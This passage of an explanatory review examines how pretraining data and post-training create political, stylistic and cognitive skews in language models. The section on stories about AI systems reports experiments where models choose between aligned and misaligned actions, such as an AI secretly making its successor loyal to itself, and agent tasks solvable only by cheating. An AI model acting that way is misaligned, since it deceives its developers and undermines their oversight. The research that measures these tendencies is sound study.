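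The direction of the skew is better established than its size. Ceron and colleagues also counted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, a method that doesn't rely on the classifier, and found a left-leaning majority in the three pretraining sets they checked.

### What a correlation of 0.88 leaves open

Ceron and colleagues then compared positions on eight policy issues, such as migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. For the training text, another language model identified the documents that support or oppose each policy, and the stance was

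$$\text{stance}=\frac{\text{support}-\text{oppose}}{\text{support}+\text{oppose}}$$

With 70 supporting and 30 opposing documents, for example, the score is 0.4. The models were tested on 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. The tests varied the wording of each statement and of the instructions, and sampled 2,160 answers per statement at a temperature of 1.

Across seven pairings of a model with a training set, the average correlation between the two sets of stances was 0.88. The five pairings that involve versions of OLMo 3 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, Falcon 2 had 0.88, and Pythia had 0.66. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. With only eight issues, even Falcon 2's correlation has a margin of error from 0.46 to 0.98.

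A more basic problem is that the training sets are so alike. Their stances point the same way on all eight issues, and the average correlation between the four pretraining sets is 0.96. If one set has a correlation of 0.92 with a model and 0.96 with a second set, the second set's correlation with the model must be at least

$$0.92\times0.96-\sqrt{(1-0.92^2)(1-0.96^2)}=0.77$$

This holds even if the model never trained on the second set. So the results show that the models resemble English web text in general, but barely test whether each model resembles its own corpus. A better test would take issues on which the training sets differ, such as economic policy, and check whether the models differ in the same way.

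The correlation also doesn't show whether the models exaggerate the slant, because it ignores scale. If the stances in the data are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, a model with stances twice as large (0.2, 0.6 and −0.4) and one with stances half as large (0.05, 0.15 and −0.1) both have a correlation of 1 with the data. Comparing the sizes directly wouldn't work either, since a share of supporting documents and a share of agreeing answers are different quantities.

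The match may have other explanations. The language models that labelled the documents may share the leanings of the models under study, which would make the data and answers look more alike. A model trained to be helpful may also favour some of the statements, such as support for free childcare, whatever its corpus contains. OLMo 3's stances became stronger after post-training, possibly because the data at that stage was more lopsided. But base models often fail to follow the instructions, and random answers pull a stance towards zero, so some of the increase may only mean that the model learned to answer consistently. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as associations, not evidence of cause.

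*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a direction in the vectors of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given one text from each party, the direction ranks them correctly 94.5 percent of the time. Strengthening or removing that component while the model was writing shifted its answers and sometimes reversed their stance. This shows that the direction affects the output, but not whether the model normally leans further along it than its corpus does.

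### Stories about AI systems

Training text also frames AI itself, from science fiction about murderous computers to research on how AI systems might deceive people. If a model learns from such text how an AI typically behaves, it may behave that way when told that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

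- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers replaced the 9 percent of documents that a list of keywords linked to AI or to hostile non-human minds.
- The third model read the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems that misbehave, amounting to about 1 percent of the total.
- The fourth model read the ordinary text plus a similar amount about AI systems that behave well.

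The test had 4,174 questions, each offering two actions, one aligned (in line with what the AI's developers and users intend) and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers had based the invented documents on one group of questions, drawn from articles and podcasts, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. They wrote none for the other group, drawn from a textbook.

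| Model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers controlled the training text, so these differences are causal evidence. However, they trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, while the bad examples had only a small effect that did not carry over.

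The models did not exaggerate the framing of the added documents. In the third model's documents, the AI always misbehaves, so a model that copied them would choose the misaligned action nearly every time. The third model chose it 51 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. The fourth model came much closer to matching its documents but still fell short. The difference may be because the positive documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects that option.

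Before post-training, documents added late had a larger effect than documents spread over all of pretraining, which also suggests caution about the size of the effect in the Llama 2 experiment. After identical post-training, the model with good examples still made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, 9 percent compared with 34 percent when the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. But the model with bad examples also did better than the unfiltered model, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

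An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* used different documents and reported a much larger effect of bad examples, from 41 to 61 percent. It also reported that good examples protected models against later training that weakened their safety. The researchers withdrew the second claim after a larger test, and wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". Good examples also do not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this happened under all four pretraining conditions that Tice and colleagues tested.

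AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on how aligned a model is, and notes that Claude 4 doesn't act like the AI in science fiction. This is a fair point about the effect's overall size, but it doesn't rule out smaller differences between models with the same post-training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this more directly. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the good documents, a second on 230,000 of the bad ones and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On the original two-option questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. When the models worked as agents on longer tasks, such as programming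 problems that they could solve only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

In OpenAI's tests of ordinary chat, the models trained on either set of documents were at least as well aligned as the copy trained on neither. On one of these tests, the bad examples helped more than the good ones. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment may make the issue more salient to a model, whether the examples are good or bad. If so, the documents' subject mattered more in those tests than their framing.

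## What pretraining fixes and what later training changes

Most people use assistants rather than base models, so a skew in the answers they get may come from the pretraining corpus or from later training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks the model's answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and rewards those that pass.

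Experiments have found that for some kinds of skew, models built on the same base stay alike despite different post-training, which suggests that the skew comes from the corpus. For other kinds, an assistant differs from its own base model, which suggests that the skew comes from post-training.

### Swapping the post-training data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, gave different base models the same post-training and measured their cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74 percent. The bias score is the difference between the two sets of answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

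Researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two collections of example answers, using three random seeds for each combination, and compared the models' scores on 32 biases. The scores of models with the same base were 11 percent closer to one another than to those of models with the other base. Models trained on the same example answers were only 4 percent closer to one another than to models trained on the other collection. The pattern was the same in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

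The base model therefore mattered more than the example answers, but neither had a strong influence. On a scale where 0 means no grouping and 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping the models by base model scored 0.10 and grouping them by example answers scored 0.03. Even when Itzhak and colleagues repeated OLMo's own post-training with a method that needs less compute, the average scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with the original assistant's.

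The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training task as well as in training text. The study of stories about AI systems isolates this effect better, because its four base models differed only in their training text. Some differences between those models remained after identical post-training.

Most of the biases hardly showed before post-training. These are the scores for three of them in the original models:

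| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring certain outcomes too strongly | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by belief | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Judging invalid arguments by belief | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

For the first two biases, most OLMo models' scores stayed negative and most T5 models' scores stayed positive after the swap. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out. But a base model that often fails to answer the question would also score near zero, whatever its tendencies. Under either explanation, the base model influenced the direction of the bias, which became visible only after fine-tuning.

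### How assistants write

Evidence from grammar and word choice suggests the opposite. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models the first 500 or so words of human texts, from academic articles to film scripts. They asked for 500 more words in the same style and compared the results with what the human authors had written next.

Assistants used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. They used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The base versions of Llama 3 used both at rates much closer to those of humans. The patterns were much the same in larger and smaller assistants.

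Word choice differed even more. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its texts. Such words are ordinary in fiction, but the assistants used them in every genre. Post-training seems to have made the models worse at matching the register of the text they were continuing. However, the task favours base models, because pretraining teaches them to continue text.

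The base and assistant versions of Llama 3 have the same architecture, so attention's softmax alone can't explain a habit that only the assistant has. Post-training may have changed the attention weights, but any such change would be a result of that training rather than the architecture.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found the same formal style in essays that people wrote with language models. These essays contained half as many pronouns and 14 percent more nouns. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight base and eight tuned models in conversation. The tuned models reused more of the grammar of the preceding text, and the increase was larger for common grammatical rules than for rare ones.

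Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for words that post-training makes more common. They had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B complete 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words, an increase of 8,342 percent. The 0.6 probably represents a single occurrence, because the base model's other low rates are multiples of it. A second occurrence would have halved the increase, but the assistant used the word about 90 times, so it clearly used the word more than the base model did. Of the 814 words that the assistant used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in the assistant's text than in the real abstracts.

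Post-training can create a verbal habit, but which habit depends on the developer's data and methods. In a small test, *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted four em dashes in 8,186 words from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none from the assistant version, while an OpenAI assistant used 14 per 1,000 words. *Not X, but When* (2026) studied a habitual construction in Mandarin that commercial models used 2.5 to 9 times as often as people. In 12 open models, both base and post-trained, the construction was mostly rarer than in human text.

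### From a slight preference to a strong one

Juzek and Ward suspect that human raters are the source of the overused words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content. In each pair, one abstract contained many more of the words that Llama's assistant overuses. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where developers often hire raters. The participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time.

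This evidence is weaker than it looks. The test that gives a significant result treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for repeated ratings, but they tested its estimate of 52.4 percent against zero instead of 50 percent. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50 percent, which isn't significant. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", the most overused of them.

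If raters do have such a preference, training can enlarge it. Preference training commonly assumes that raters choose one answer over another with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $r$ is an answer's reward. It then looks for a model with a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. With $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

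A preference of 52.4 to 47.6 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.096. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of the preferred kind of answer rise by a factor of $e^{0.96}$, or 2.6. If $\beta$ is 0.05, they rise by a factor of 6.8. These factors assume ideal training run to its end point, and real training usually stops earlier, but they show how a preference too slight to notice in any single rating can visibly change what a model writes.

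Raters may also reward text for being typical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators favoured answers that a base model finds likely, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Suppose this adds $\alpha\log\pi_0(y)$ to the reward. With everything else equal, the best trade-off becomes

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

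If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect as a decoding temperature of 0.5. But the change is in the weights, so it persists when sampling at a temperature of 1. Post-training can therefore enlarge a skew that came from the corpus, even if the raters have no opinion about its subject.

Replacing human raters with models may not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that model judges favor text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

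Researchers disagree about which training stage does most to narrow a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding by Liu that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which used one-word answers in 96 categories, instead concluded that pretraining had already set the favourite in most categories and supervised fine-tuning strengthened it. Its base models ranked the answer most common among language models first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning left this share unchanged but raised the top answer's probability, relative to its main rivals, from 0.44 to 0.58. Later stages changed little.

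But fine-tuning can also change which answer a model gives most often. When asked about 200 times to pick a word, the OLMo base model never chose "serendipity". After supervised fine-tuning, it chose "serendipity" 14 percent of the time, more often than any other word, although the word appeared in fewer than 1 in 5,000 of the fine-tuning examples. Some of those examples showed a tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" was the word it returned most often. A word's overall frequency may matter less than its frequency in examples that resemble the question.

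Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a pattern from the corpus. *Echo Chamber* (2025) pretrained small models on different mixtures of mathematical text and found that reinforcement learning amplified one kind of output from the mixture and suppressed the others.

### A bias that no rater wants

Preference training can amplify a feature that raters don't favor if it tends to occur in better answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) with a harmless "bias", the use of the word "AI". They trained a model to give good answers that contain the word and poor answers that don't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by how helpful and harmless they were. In 41 percent of the resulting pairs only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.1 percent only the rejected one did. Between answers with similar content, however, GPT-4.1 chose the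 one without "AI" 79 percent of the time.

The pairs record which answer raters preferred but not why. A reward model, which learns from such pairs to predict raters' preferences, therefore learned to reward answers for containing "AI" as well as for their quality. When Hahm and colleagues trained the original model using this reward, the share of its answers containing "AI" rose from 19 to 100 percent.

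They then tested whether biased preference data could have this effect on clean models, in which the word "AI" had no link to quality. Reinforcement learning with reward models trained on the same preference data raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 10.0 to 21.4 percent in Qwen3 4B, and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent in Llama 3.2 3B.

The increase in Qwen is convincing. If each figure comes from 500 answers, as in the main experiment, the increase in Llama is from 55 answers to 75, just short of statistical significance. Hahm and colleagues don't report the same training with unbiased preferences, which would show how much of the increase happens without the bias. Both increases are far smaller than the one in the original model, so most of that larger increase depended on the model already associating the word with quality.

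However, a small amount of biased data may be enough to amplify a word. In a separate test, Hahm and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several answers. Biasing 5 percent of the preference pairs amplified the word about as much as the original dataset did. Political bias could enter in the same way. Hahm and colleagues cite work by Fulay and colleagues in which reward models trained to prefer truthful statements showed a political bias. OLMo 3's post-training data is also more politically lopsided than its corpus.

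### Expansion and compression

Post-training also changes the geometry of a model's vectors, though not always in the way its answers would suggest. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), measured how many directions the vectors effectively use. If direction $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the variation, then

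$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Two directions with equal shares of the variation give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90 percent and the other 10 percent, the effective rank is 1.38.

In OLMo 2 and Pythia, pretraining went through three phases. The vectors first collapsed onto a few directions while the learning rate was rising. They then expanded, their effective rank growing two- to threefold, and later contracted again as variation became concentrated in the strongest directions. In Pythia, the model's predictions most closely matched counts of short word sequences in the corpus late in the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose mostly during the contraction. This fits the view that models learn local word statistics first and make better use of longer contexts later.

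Skewed word frequencies may help cause these phases. Li and colleagues reproduced them in a simple model without attention, in which frequent tokens separated from the rest before rare ones did. The phases disappeared when all tokens were equally common, or when the vectors had as many entries as there were tokens, and the vectors instead expanded steadily and then levelled off.

For post-training, they followed an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 through three stages:

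| Stage | Effective rank | Associated change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Rises | Closer fit to the example answers, worse fit to different ones |
| Preference training | Rises | None measured directly |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Falls | Fewer kinds of solution |

The first change in behaviour was measured on a smaller OLMo model, and the last appeared in competition mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. It had become more reliable at its usual methods but had lost some unusual ones that occasionally worked.

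Li and colleagues found that preference training raised the effective rank, while Liu found that it made answers less varied. These results are compatible because Li and colleagues measured vectors for ordinary web text, not for the model's own answers, and a model can represent text in more directions while still giving the same few responses. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, and none of their tests measures social or political bias.

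### Training on a model's own output

Text from assistants ends up on the web and in later training sets, so one model's skew can become part of the next model's corpus. Suppose that people call a bread roll a "roll" 90 percent of the time, a "bun" 9 percent and a "barm" 1 percent, and that a model has learned these shares exactly. Its developer trains a new model on only 100 examples written by the old one. The chance that none of them contains "barm" is

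$$0.99^{100}=0.37$$

If "barm" does not appear, the new model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model trained only on that model's output can recover the word. If it does appear, its share may rise to 2 or 3 percent. These gains offset the losses, so its average share over many such experiments stays at 1 percent. Each chain of models eventually settles on a single word by chance, without any systematic preference for the common one. That word is "roll" in 90 percent of chains and "barm" in 1 percent.

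Han and colleagues analysed what happens when each round of training combines human choices with choices from the previous model. They assume that each model learns the frequencies in its data exactly, so attention plays no part. They measure concentration by the chance that two random picks are the same, which is 0.9² + 0.09² + 0.01² = 0.818 in the example, and they prove that it rises with every round. With 100 human choices and 100 from the previous model in each round after the first, their formula gives the second row:

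| Training data in each round | Concentration after many rounds |
|---|---|
| Model output only | 1.000 |
| Half model output, half the same 100 human choices every time | 0.821 |
| Half model output, half new human choices every time | 0.819 |

Mixing in human text stops the collapse, and concentration levels off close to where it started. Han and colleagues describe the human choices as fresh in each round, but their proof reuses the same ones. The third row gives the result of redoing the calculation with fresh choices. With those choices, their proposition fails for this example, because concentration reaches 0.820 after the first round and then falls slightly.

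Fresh human text can also bring back lost words. If "barm" has disappeared, 100 new human choices have a 63 percent chance of including it. The word can't return if the developer keeps reusing an old sample that lacks it.

When each new model is trained on the previous model's output, a systematic preference for the common option can develop if something sharpens that output between rounds, as preference training or a low decoding temperature would. Suppose the first model chooses "he" 60 percent of the time and "she" 40 percent, and each new model learns from a very large sample that the previous one generated at a temperature of 0.9. After 20 rounds, the share of "he" is 97 percent. If half of each training set is human text with the original split, the share settles at about 61 percent.

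This works only if the human half is independent of the models, which is becoming harder to ensure. Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models are making people's writing styles more similar, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Recent web text may therefore carry some of the assistants' habits into the next corpus, even when a person wrote it. Older text avoids this problem, but it lacks new words and events.
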